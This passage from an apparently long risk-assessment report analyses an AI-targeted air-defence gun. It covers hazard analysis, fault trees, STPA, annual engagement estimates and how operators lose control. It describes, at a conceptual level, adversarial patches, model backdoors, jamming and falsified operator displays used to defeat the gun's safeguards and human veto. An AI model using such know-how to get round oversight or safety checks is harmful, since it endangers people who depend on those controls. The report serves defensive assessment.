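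The base could instead send wide objects to the operator for approval, which would make the result depend on the operator. In either case, the test report should give the rate of missed attackers beside the attack success rate.

### When to call a vulnerability mitigated

Programmes often record a vulnerability as "mitigated" once someone has installed a defence. A more useful rule would tie the label to the evidence for the defence and to the number the assessor enters.

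| Label | Evidence | Attack success rate to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | An adaptive red team with at least the opponent's knowledge, access and budget attacked the finished system; the 95% upper bound on its success is below a limit that the programme set in advance; and the side effects are acceptable | The upper bound |
| Partly mitigated | The same kind of test shows a clear fall from the undefended rate, but the upper bound is above the limit or the side effects are too great | The adaptive rate, with its interval |
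| Unmitigated | There is no defence, or the only evidence is an old attack or the manufacturer's claim, or an adaptive attack works about as well as before | The undefended rate |

The panel on the helicopter is partly mitigated. The late reply remains unmitigated despite 820 clean runs, because the intruder only has to wait longer. The steel stops could justify a "mitigated" label for helicopters on the approach path, once inspectors have measured where the barrel can point and a red team has tried to get round the stops. Helicopters elsewhere would still be at risk.

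If the limit on attack success is 1%, a red team using its best adaptive attack has to fail in all of about 300 independent trials. If a programme has set no limit, nothing qualifies as mitigated. A certificate can replace some of the trials, but only for attacks that meet its assumptions, so an attack that adds a second patch or uses a larger one than the certificate assumes needs its own test.

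Each label applies to one attack, one opponent and one outcome. The size check partly mitigates the panel on the helicopter, but it also creates the weakness that the framed drone exploits. That weakness needs its own entry, labelled "unmitigated" for now.

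## Estimating the risk of unintended engagements

A commander cannot infer from an attack success rate of 20% how often the gun will fire on a friendly helicopter, because opponents may rarely try the attack, and when they do, other safeguards may stop the gun. The assessor combines these facts in a hazard analysis, which sets out how a system could cause harm, how serious the harm would be and how often to expect it.

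The US Department of Defense's standard for estimating risk in weapons programmes is *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage (a "mishap"). The department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to apply the standard.

### Where a vulnerability belongs in the analysis

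The base's hazard list already includes "gun fires on a friendly helicopter", with causes such as a dirty lens or a dead transponder battery. The printed panel is one more cause, so it goes under the same hazard. If the assessor listed it separately, the two modest risks might each look acceptable even though their combined risk would not.

Other vulnerabilities create hazards that are missing from the hazard list, because engineers usually draw it up by imagining faults. For example, an opponent can fly a cheap drone low along the fence where there is a housing estate behind it. The gun correctly fires at the hostile drone, and rounds land on the houses. This hazard needs its own entry because it endangers different people, whom the friendly-identification signal does not protect.

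A backdoor in a purchased model is harder to include in the estimate because the assessor doesn't know whether one exists. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting its risk to zero. The assessor can instead bound the risk by assuming that a trigger exists and always works, then checking what would still stop the gun. If only the friendly reply and the operator would, the base at least knows how much depends on them. For a known attack with few trials, the assessor can use the upper end of the test interval as the bound.

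Some of these unknowns may last for years. In *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, a project for the US Navy, Berzins, Barton and Kroll (2021) found that several hazards of AI in weapons had no effective mitigation. They knew of no effective defence against adversarial examples, although they reported that their own new defence outperformed earlier ones.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. If the events are independent and have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the gates give

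$$P_{\text{AND}}=\prod_i p_i,\qquad P_{\text{OR}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

For the gun, an AND gate joins three events: the model gives a helicopter a drone score above 0.9, no valid friendly reply arrives in time, and the operator fails to stop the countdown. An OR gate below each event joins its possible causes. The high drone score, for example, could come from a panel, a backdoor, altered image data or an ordinary error.

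Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the unwanted event. With four causes of a wrong label, three of a missing reply and two of a failed stop, the tree seems to have 24 minimal cut sets, each with three causes. But an intruder on the base's network might alter images, discard replies and block the stop command, in which case the same cause appears in all three branches. If the chance of such an intrusion is 1 in 100, the chance that it causes all three failures is also 1 in 100. Treating the failures as independent would wrongly give one in a million.

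Fault trees are less useful for finding timing problems. In the late-reply attack described earlier, the transponder, the radio and the firing rules all work as designed, so an analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss it.

### Unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands instead of broken parts. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to each controller. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, shown here for two of the gun's commands.

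| How the command is unsafe | Fire | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A hostile drone reaches the base | The gun fires on a helicopter |
| It comes when it should not | The gun fires on a helicopter | The gun is off during a real attack |
| It comes too early or too late | The gun fires before the friendly reply arrives | The command arrives after the countdown ends |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The burst continues as a helicopter passes behind the target | The stop lapses and the countdown resumes |

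The analyst then works out why a person or program would issue the command in those circumstances. The usual reason is an incorrect assessment of the situation, which can occur even when every component is working properly.

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec, in which the analyst also asks how an opponent could deliberately cause each situation. An opponent could cause a shot to be fired before the friendly reply arrives, for example, by jamming the reply, holding it back on the network or deleting the helicopter's code from the list. An analyst who started with a catalogue of radio attacks might have found only the jamming.

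System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) produces scenarios without probabilities, so it works well as a step before fault tree analysis. Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of scenarios for which they have figures, but not to find out that a scenario is missing.

### The annual estimate

Suppose a second helicopter squadron moves to the base and raises friendly helicopter flights to 2,000 a year. The small group outside the fence attacks 1% of them with the printed panel and a cheap jammer. All these figures are invented, including the 40%, which comes from the invented test flights.

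| Step | Share that continues | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly helicopter flights | | 2,000 |
| The group attacks | 1% | 20 |
| The attack reaches the camera as planned | 50% | 10 |
| The model labels the helicopter a drone | 40% | 4 |
| No valid friendly reply arrives in time | 25% | 1 |
| The operator does not stop the gun | 20% | 0.2 |

The result is 0.2 unintended engagements a year, or one every five years on average. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in a given year is

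$$1-e^{-0.2}\approx18\%$$

Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. The 40% from the test flights covers only panels that were already in place and in view, so the assessor can multiply it by the share of attacks that reach the camera (50%). If some flights had included crooked or half-hidden panels, multiplying would count the same difficulty twice.

Without an attack, suppose the model mislabels one helicopter in 10,000. The same two safeguards then leave

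$$2{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times0.25\times0.20=0.01$$

unintended engagements a year. This is probably too high, because more replies get through when nobody is jamming them. The earlier figure of one false countdown in 3,000 passes also covered friendly drones, which can trigger a countdown through a lost reply alone. They need their own calculation, without the mislabelling step.

So the 1% of flights that the group attacks contribute 20 times as much risk as all ordinary errors. The size check halves the panel's success rate to 20%, which lowers the figure for attacked flights to 0.1. If the group attacked every flight, the figure without the size check would be 20.

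More test flights would do little to improve the estimate, because the main uncertainty is the share of flights that the group will attack, which nobody has measured. A share of 0.1% would give 0.02 engagements a year, and a share of 10% would give 2. By comparison, the interval for the panel's success rate, 29% to 51%, corresponds to between 0.15 and 0.26 engagements a year, even after allowing for similarities between flights on the same evening.

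### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication in the table assumes that the friendly reply is as likely to get through when the panel works as when it doesn't. Write $W$ for a wrong label and $R$ for a missing reply. The correct expression for both is

$$P(W\text{ and }R)=P(W)\,P(R\mid W)$$

where the last term is the chance of a missing reply given that the label is already wrong. If the group has a better jammer, which blocks the reply whenever the panel works, that term is 1 instead of 0.25. The estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

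Partial dependence matters too. If a share $\beta$ of the successful panel attacks also block the reply for certain, and the rest do so a quarter of the time, the annual figure is

$$4\times\big[\beta+0.25(1-\beta)\big]\times0.2=0.2+0.6\beta$$

It doubles when $\beta$ is only a third. Engineers use a similar adjustment for common-cause failures, such as one flood disabling two pumps. They can sometimes estimate the share from past breakdowns, but an opponent can raise it by buying better equipment.

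With both the size check and the better jammer, the figure is 0.4, twice the original estimate, even though the base has added a working defence. Joint tests can measure the dependence between the two safeguards if testers count how often both fail on the same approach. The operator's veto may not be independent either, since a display that shows no friendly reply makes the countdown look justified.

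### The standard's scale

MIL-STD-882E has four categories of severity: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Shooting down a crewed helicopter is catastrophic. A burst that misses the helicopter is an unintended engagement but not a mishap, because nothing is harmed, so the 0.2 is not the rate of helicopters lost. The catastrophic category still applies because it depends on what could result.

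The Department of Defense also defines six levels of probability. An appendix gives example ranges, which programmes need not adopt.

| Probability level | Example range | Risk if the mishap is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | At least 1 in 10 | High |
| Probable | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
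| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated |

Each range is a rate per unit of exposure. The appendix allows a programme to choose flight hours, missile firings, years of service or the life of one item as the unit, and the choice greatly affects the gun's rating.

| Case | Engagements per year | Engagements per flight | Risk by year | Risk by flight |
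|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.000005 | High | Serious |
| 1% of flights attacked | 0.2 | 0.0001 | High | Serious |
| The same, with the size check | 0.1 | 0.00005 | High | Serious |
| The attack also blocks the reply | 0.8 | 0.0004 | High | Serious |
| Every flight attacked | 20 | 0.01 | High | High |

A manufacturer can lower the risk rating from "high" to "serious" in four of the five cases by measuring probability per flight. The standard requires programmes to document their definitions, so a reader can notice this choice. For deliberate attacks, a year or the gun's service life is a better unit, because doubling the number of helicopter flights would roughly double the number of ordinary errors but would give the group outside the fence no reason to attack twice as often.

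The scale is also too coarse to show whether a defence helped, since the size check halves the estimate but the rating stays the same in both columns. The numbers therefore belong in the report beside the rating.

The "eliminated" level applies only to hazards that are no longer present, so training and warnings cannot achieve it. The steel stops on the barrel might achieve it for helicopters on the protected path. In the standard's order of preference, removing a hazard by design comes first and procedures and training come last. Programmes should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic hazards.

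These tables still appear to be current. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, added civilian harm to the standard and made some minor edits, and lists no change to the risk tables. The addition of civilian harm gives the assessor another reason to list the houses behind the fence. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), marks the amended edition as active. A replacement may follow, since DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps, but a new edition depended on the group's recommendation and a higher council's approval.

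### Why software gets a different rating

The Department of Defense's safety standard rates a software function by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has. Together these give a software criticality index, which determines how much checking the function needs. The standard does not allow programmes to judge software by severity and probability alone. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, but most software is written for one application and has no such history.

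| Control category | What the software does | Index if the mishap is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
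| Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent a mishap | 3 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls safety-related hardware nor supplies safety-related information | 5 |

An index of 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 requires the same work except for the code analysis. A programme that skips the work required for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

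The gun's decision logic seems semi-autonomous, because the operator has six seconds to intervene. It is arguably autonomous, because the operator's display uses the same data as the logic and so isn't an independent safeguard. The index is 1 under either classification. It would be 2 if the gun waited for the operator's approval and had several independent safeguards.

This approach avoids inventing a failure rate, and it suits the decision logic, whose code an engineer can read line by line. It suits the image model less well because the model's weights may contain a backdoor even if the code that runs it is flawless. An assessor who completes every listed task may therefore still know little about how the model responds to a panel. The standard makes clear that the index itself is not an estimate of risk.

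An optional table in the standard rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions still stand between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap. Two remaining safeguards make the risk medium, one makes it serious, and none makes it high. If the assessor treats the model's weakness to panels as a design defect, the friendly reply and the operator remain as safeguards, so the risk is medium. If the same attack also jams the reply, the risk is serious, and if an intruder can falsify the display as well, it is high. The rating from the annual estimate was high even in the first case, so the assessor should report which method produced a rating. Counting safeguards at least shows when they are no longer independent, and it doesn't require guessing how often the opponent will attack.

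### The dispute over attack probabilities

That guess has long been controversial in terrorism research, where a common formula is risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The gun's annual estimate has the same form. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on the formula can fail to direct protective spending where it reduces risk most.

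One problem is that the factors depend on each other. Suppose the gun's crew lets 5% of false countdowns run when alert and 35% when tired, and is tired on half of all evenings. The average is the 20% used in the estimate. But an opponent who sends up balloons for three nights and attacks on the fourth always meets a tired crew, which raises the annual figure from 0.2 to 0.35 even though he has not improved his panel or attacked more often.

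Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attack has no fixed probability for the defender to estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking may avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and choose the third. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose the attack the experts think would succeed most easily. Any ranking, even a random one, would then come true.

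Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at each of the two. A defender who follows a conventional analysis expects attack B and puts all the protection there.

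Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he attacks B. Otherwise he turns to A. Protecting only B saves on average

$$0.6\times900{,}000=540{,}000\text{ lives}$$

while protecting both lightly saves

$$0.6\times800{,}000+0.4\times0.3\times800{,}000=576{,}000\text{ lives}$$

The defender protected the wrong target despite estimating the chances of success correctly. If the attacker can investigate both options, the chance of any attack falls to 72%, because he sometimes learns that neither would work.

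The intelligence service in the gun's threat model is in this position. With its own copy of the gun's model, it can test patterns beforehand and bring only one that works. The 40% success rate from the test flights would then underestimate how often its attacks succeed, and it would make fewer attacks than the number of patterns it devises suggests.

Barry Ezell, one of the researchers whose approach Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have. They also doubted that good scores on past data show an ability to predict attacks. They quoted an evaluation of a military system for forecasting crises, in which crude models that relied partly on past events came close to the targets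 of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. A model that only projects the past forward misses every new conflict. An analyst who predicted a sixth quiet year at the base from the previous five would also look accurate until the first attack.

Brown and Cox make a strong case against treating the 1% as if it were a component's failure rate, but a weaker one against using any number at all. Anyone who decides how many guards to post at a base is acting on some view of how likely an attack is, and that view is harder to criticise if it is unstated. Their examples also assume particular rules for how the attacker chooses, but a small group with one panel and one van may have few choices to make.

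### Working without a probability of attack

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), uses a rating of attack feasibility in place of a probability. In one of its methods, the assessor considers how long the attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how limited the opportunity to attack is. The rating runs from very low to high, and the assessor combines it with the impact to get a risk value.

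For the gun, the panel would get a higher feasibility rating than a backdoor in the supplier's data, because it needs weeks of work and brief access to a helicopter, while the backdoor needs months of work and a contact at the company. Such ratings help in deciding which attacks to defend against, and engineers can check them by trying the attacks. But they measure difficulty and leave out motive. The intelligence service has the time, money and contact that the backdoor requires, so a "very low" rating would be little help in predicting whether it will use one. Ratings also go out of date when someone publishes a tool that replaces the expertise.

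An assessor can instead calculate the result for several scenarios and choose the measure whose worst result is least bad. Brown and Cox recommend a version called robust optimisation, in which the defender considers every set of attack probabilities consistent with what is known. Suppose the base can afford either the size check or a new radio that cuts missing replies under jamming from 25% to 5%. The table gives the chance that one attempted attack ends in an unintended engagement.

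| Scenario | No new measure | Size check | New radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel and cheap jammer | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Panel, with the helicopter's code deleted from the gun's list | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The radio performs better against the jammer, but the size check has the lower worst-case risk, 2% compared with 4%. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how likely either scenario is, but it does depend on which scenarios are in the table. If the table includes a scenario that defeats every measure equally, all the measures have the same worst-case risk, and the comparison can't be used to choose between them.

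Extreme scenarios can also be unrealistic. An attack on every flight could never produce the estimated 20 unintended engagements a year, because the base would switch the gun off after the first one or two. The bound is more useful when stated as the average time to the first engagement, which is about 18 days at 2,000 attacks a year and a 1% chance for each.

Game models are meant to predict the attack from the opponent's interests. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox and colleagues, who favour models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. Suppose helicopters park on two pads, and one patrol can watch one pad each night and stop any tampering there. If the patrol always watches the busier pad, an observant opponent always uses the other, and his chance of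 success per attempt stays at 1%, as if there were no patrol. Choosing which pad to watch by tossing a coin each evening reduces that chance to 0.5%, whichever pad he chooses.

Here the model can produce useful recommendations from very little information. Using it to compare a patrol with a new radio takes far more, including what the opponent wants, what he can see and what each attack requires of him. A group that mainly wants footage of the gun firing might make attempts that the model would class as hopeless.

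The simplest reply is to report risk conditional on an attack. The last four steps of the annual estimate multiply to

$$0.5\times0.4\times0.25\times0.2=1\%$$

per attempt. Anyone with a view on the number of attempts, $N$, can multiply it by 0.01. If a commander will accept at most 0.05 engagements a year from this cause, the gun is within the limit up to five attempts a year. An intelligence officer may find it easier to say whether five is plausible than to produce a probability from nothing.

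The 1% still depends on the opponent's choices. It becomes 1.75% if he waits for a tired crew and 4% if his jammer always works, and later attempts may be more likely to succeed because he has learned from earlier ones. The condition therefore has to describe the whole attack, such as "a printed panel and a cheap jammer, on an evening chosen at random". Because the figure assumes an attack, it also doesn't reflect how much guards or prosecutions discourage people from trying.

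The assessment of the gun should give the conditional figure first, because most of what goes into it can be tested, and then annual results for a few stated numbers of attempts. Feasibility ratings can help in choosing those numbers, and the worst-case comparison can help in choosing defences. The 1% of flights attacked is still an assumption, so a single annual figure of 0.2 shouldn't appear without it.

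### A qualitative framework for autonomous weapons

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues approach the problem from international regulation, adapting a framework from climate research in which hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response determine risk. For the gun, the hazard includes a model that panels can fool, and the exposure is the helicopters and people within range. The vulnerability includes whatever makes them easier to harm, such as an unreliable transponder. The response is the base's means of limiting the harm, such as the stop button.

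The framework from Blanchard and colleagues covers factors that the annual estimate leaves out. It counts adversarial attacks and data poisoning among the sources of hazard, alongside the weapon's payload and range. It also includes risks from outside the system, such as political pressure to field a weapon before full testing. These factors can combine or trigger one another, but the framework doesn't provide a way to calculate the size of these effects.

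Blanchard and colleagues then place severity and likelihood on an illustrative matrix with five levels of each. The lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 0.20, and even a major harm in that band counts as a low risk. The gun's 18% chance of firing on a helicopter within a year would fall in that band, although it is high under the American standard's example ranges. The matrix has no unit of time, so the same gun would move up several bands if the assessor considered ten years instead of one. They offer the matrix as a starting point and acknowledge the criticisms of such matrices, but it would need much stricter bands before anyone used it to assess a weapon.

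Their treatment of background knowledge is more useful. An assessor grades the evidence behind each likelihood as strong, medium or weak, and weak evidence can raise the risk rating. In their example, a low probability of mistaken targeting based on weak knowledge could count as much as a higher probability of an adversarial attack based on strong knowledge. For the gun, the grades would usually be reversed, because test flights can provide fairly strong evidence about ordinary errors, while there is very little evidence for the probability of an attack. Marking the 1% as "weak" would show a commander that the 0.2 and the 0.01 are not equally reliable.

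Blanchard and colleagues also treat the tolerable level of risk as a separate question, on which a community has to weigh legal and ethical principles against the military interest. They suggest a ratio for this:

$$W_{x,y}=\frac{I_x\,W_x}{C_y\,W_y}$$

Here $I_x$ is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants, and $C_y$ is how important the competing interest is in the given case. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the general weights of the two. A higher ratio means less tolerance of the weapon's risk. The paper gives no numbers for these terms because there is no agreed basis for them, so for now the ratio mainly helps people in a negotiation see which term they disagree about.

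### What an expected count hides

Two guns can each have an expected 0.2 unintended engagements a year but pose very different dangers if one would hit friendly drones and the other helicopters with ten people aboard. The severity categories distinguish these two cases, but a helicopter carrying only a pilot gets the same rating as one carrying ten people, because one death is enough for the catastrophic category. The assessor should therefore count expected engagements separately for each kind of target and state how many people are likely to be aboard.

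An average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or together. Suppose 40 bases use the same gun, with an expected 0.2 unintended engagements a year at each base, or eight in total. If the causes are local and unrelated, most years will have between about five and eleven, and fewer than one year in a thousand will have 20 or more. After the first few, the manufacturer can look for a remedy and warn the other bases.

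Now suppose the cause is a backdoor in a shared update, and each year there is a 20% chance that an opponent uses it against all 40 guns on the same day. The expected number is again

$$0.2\times40=8$$

but four years in five bring no engagements at all, and the remaining year brings 40. With ten people in each helicopter, up to 400 could die before anyone knew there was a fault. The fleet's record would look excellent until that day. It would look better, in fact, than the record of the fleet with unrelated faults.

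The standard describes probability separately for a single item and for a fleet, and its appendix advises programmes to define the fleet's size. This helps them estimate the total but not how failures cluster. Safety engineers in other industries often plot an F–N curve, which shows the expected frequency of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. For $N=400$, the frequency is close to zero for the fleet with unrelated faults and as high as 0.2 a year for the fleet with the shared backdoor.

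## Assessing loss of effective control

The annual estimate of shots at the wrong target doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the gun. The assessor therefore also has to estimate how people could lose control of it, how long they would take to notice, and what the gun could do in the meantime.

Scharre (2016), in the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides effective control into the ability to predict how the system will behave where it is used and the ability to correct it when it behaves in a way its operators did not intend. He treats any departure from the operator's intention as a loss of control, so even a false countdown that the operator stops would count. The working definition used so far is narrower and excludes that countdown, because the operator could still stop the gun.

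### Four ways to lose control

| How people lose control | Attack that produces it | Sign that would reveal it | Test that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider issues commands | Stolen key or access to the gun's network | The gun moves or fires without a matching entry in the operator's log | A red team sends commands to the disarmed gun; testers record how many it obeys and when the crew notices |
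| The stop command does not arrive | Jamming, cutting or delaying the link | Missing or late acknowledgements | Testers press stop at random moments and time the gun's response |
| The operator sees a false picture | Altered video, labels or friendly replies | Disagreement with a source the attacker cannot reach, such as a lookout | Testers falsify the display of the disarmed gun and count the false countdowns that the crew stops |
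| The gun acts faster than anyone can judge | Many targets at once, or delays that use up the countdown | The operator presses stop after the shot, or never | Testers add targets until the crew starts to miss false countdowns |

### Commands from an outsider

An intruder who can send commands might turn the barrel, switch the gun off or lower the score it needs to fire. The clearest sign is a mismatch between what the legitimate controller ordered and what the machine did. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this sign to protect a simulated car. Their software compares the curve the car planned with the curve it drove, and also monitors the time to a collision and unusual lidar readings. It combines the three signs into one risk score:

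$$\text{risk}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-w_i r_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $r_i$ is the strength of sign $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its learned weight. When the score passes a threshold, the software blends a safer action, such as a lower speed, into the planned one. A person can take over at any time.

In the tests, false commands changed the steering or acceleration by up to half the full range, in a five-second burst every thirty seconds. An attack counted as successful if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds after a burst. With the defence running, 34% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of attacks that put a phantom obstacle into the lidar data. The attacks followed a fixed schedule, and an opponent who knew about the defence might succeed more often.

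With equal weights, the formula gives a score of only 0.33 when one sign is at full strength and 0.70 when all three are. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss an attack that appeared only in the steering. A separate alarm for each sign would be safer for the gun.

To detect an intruder, the gun's designers could compare the orders from the operator's console with the movements of the barrel. This would not catch an intruder who works through the console, because the orders and movements would match. In that case, the operator would have to notice an order he never gave.

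### A stop command that does not arrive

A cut link can look the same as a working link with nothing to send. Suppose the crew tests the link that carries the stop command from the console to the gun only at the start of each 12-hour shift. If the link fails at a random moment, it stays broken for six hours on average before the next test. An opponent who knows the schedule can cut it just after a test, so that the failure goes unnoticed for nearly twelve hours. If the console and the gun exchange a signed message every second, the crew learns of a cut within seconds.

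The effect of losing the link depends on how the gun is set to respond. Scharre describes three options for uncrewed vehicles. A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that people have already authorised, a fail-dangerous one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a fail-deadly one may attack new targets. An opponent who jams the link can shut down the base's defence if the gun is fail-safe, but removes the operator's veto if it is fail-deadly.

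Scharre notes that crews of existing supervised weapons usually work on the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon, have wired connections to it, and can disable it by hand. A switch at the foot of the mast could cut power to the gun's firing circuit whatever the software did. A guard who needs 90 seconds to reach the switch can't prevent a shot after a six-second countdown, but he can prevent later ones. The assessor should record both the time needed to stop the current shot and the time needed to stop the gun altogether.

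### Why the operator's veto is not independent

In the annual estimate, the operator stops 80% of false countdowns, but only because his screen is accurate. If the screen is falsified, even an excellent operator will let the gun fire.

The attacks in the estimate produce four wrong labels a year. Each wrong label starts a countdown, and the friendly reply, which is the gun's only cross-check on the label, stops three of the four. The table gives the number of unintended engagements per year when an intruder defeats the display, the cross-check or both.

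| | Cross-check works as estimated | Cross-check also fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful display | $4\times0.25\times0.2=0.2$ | $4\times1\times0.2=0.8$ |
| False display | $4\times0.25\times1=1$ | $4\times1\times1=4$ |

A false display alone raises the risk to five times its original level, and fooling the cross-check as well raises it to twenty times that level. The small group outside the fence could not do this without an insider, so the assessor should also report the chance per attempt, which rises from 1% to 5% and then to 20%.

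The intruder does not have to falsify the display every time. If he does so for a share $\gamma$ of the false countdowns, the annual figure with a working cross-check is

$$\gamma+0.2(1-\gamma)=0.2+0.8\gamma$$

and it doubles when $\gamma$ is only a quarter.

People and models tend to make different mistakes on the same image. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generated software and its checking, cites evidence that adversarial changes to images affect people only under severe time limits, and much less than they affect models. But it argues that a human checker's independence has to be measured, and that a badly organised review easily destroys that independence.

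At the base, whether the operator can check the model's label depends on what the screen shows. Live video from a separate camera and cable lets him see the object for himself. If he has only a map of icons, he sees nothing but the label, so his approval adds no information.

Showing an explanation beside the label would not solve this, because an attacker can corrupt the explanation too. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes an experiment in which software correctly labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck, but its explanation pointed to the cloudy sky instead of the truck.

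### Too little time to judge

Delays always leave the operator with less than the full six seconds to press stop. Suppose the screen lags by half a second and the stop command takes another half second to reach the gun, leaving five seconds. In 100 trials with false countdowns, the operator presses stop within five seconds in 80 cases, but within 3.5 seconds in only 62. An intruder who adds a delay of 1.5 seconds then raises the share of missed stops from 20% to 38%, and the annual figure from 0.2 to 0.38, even though every image on the screen is genuine.

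An opponent outside the fence can use up the operator's time with cheap drones. If the camera spends two seconds on each track, countdowns start two seconds apart. If the operator needs three seconds to judge each track, he falls a second further behind every time. Even without any delays, he finishes judging the fourth track just as its countdown ends, and the gun fires at the fifth a second before he has decided. Four drones flying ahead of a mislabelled helicopter would therefore be enough to make the gun fire at the helicopter before he could judge it. The operator could stop the gun altogether, but then the drones would get through.

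*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the same concern about pilots who supervise armed drones. A pilot who must choose quickly from a machine's list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. The article cites research suggesting that controllers of some existing weapons feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervised weapons have killed friendly crews without interference from an opponent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. This account follows Scharre, who draws on official reports and correspondence with an Army researcher.

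In March, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The friend-or-foe system should have prevented the mistake, but it failed, as it had in many exercises. The battery's operators had to approve the shot and did so, killing the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

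After that, crews kept their batteries on standby. On 2 April, one battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired at once. The missile hit an American F/A-18 nearby and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

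In the Tornado case, the label was wrong, the reply was missing and the operator approved the engagement. The gun also relies on the label, the reply and the operator's approval as its three safeguards. In the F/A-18 case, the operator instead misunderstood the weapon's own state. Testers at the base should therefore ask crews, at random moments, what the gun will do next if nobody touches it.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 52%. The rate per encounter was tiny, because 60 batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, creating possibly millions of chances for a mistake. That rate is useful for predicting accidents, but a crew deciding whether to believe a target label needs the 18%, which measures how often the system was wrong once it was about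 to fire.

Scharre also sees evidence that people limited the damage, because crews could halt the batteries after each mistake. The danger remained after the Tornado was shot down, and a day later an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. A fully autonomous battery with the same faults might have kept firing.

### How often people catch wrong advice

The 20% for missed stops is an assumption, and experiments suggest that the true share depends heavily on how people receive the machine's advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that advice, can make people follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

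*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against a guide, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

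Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. (The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio.) Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

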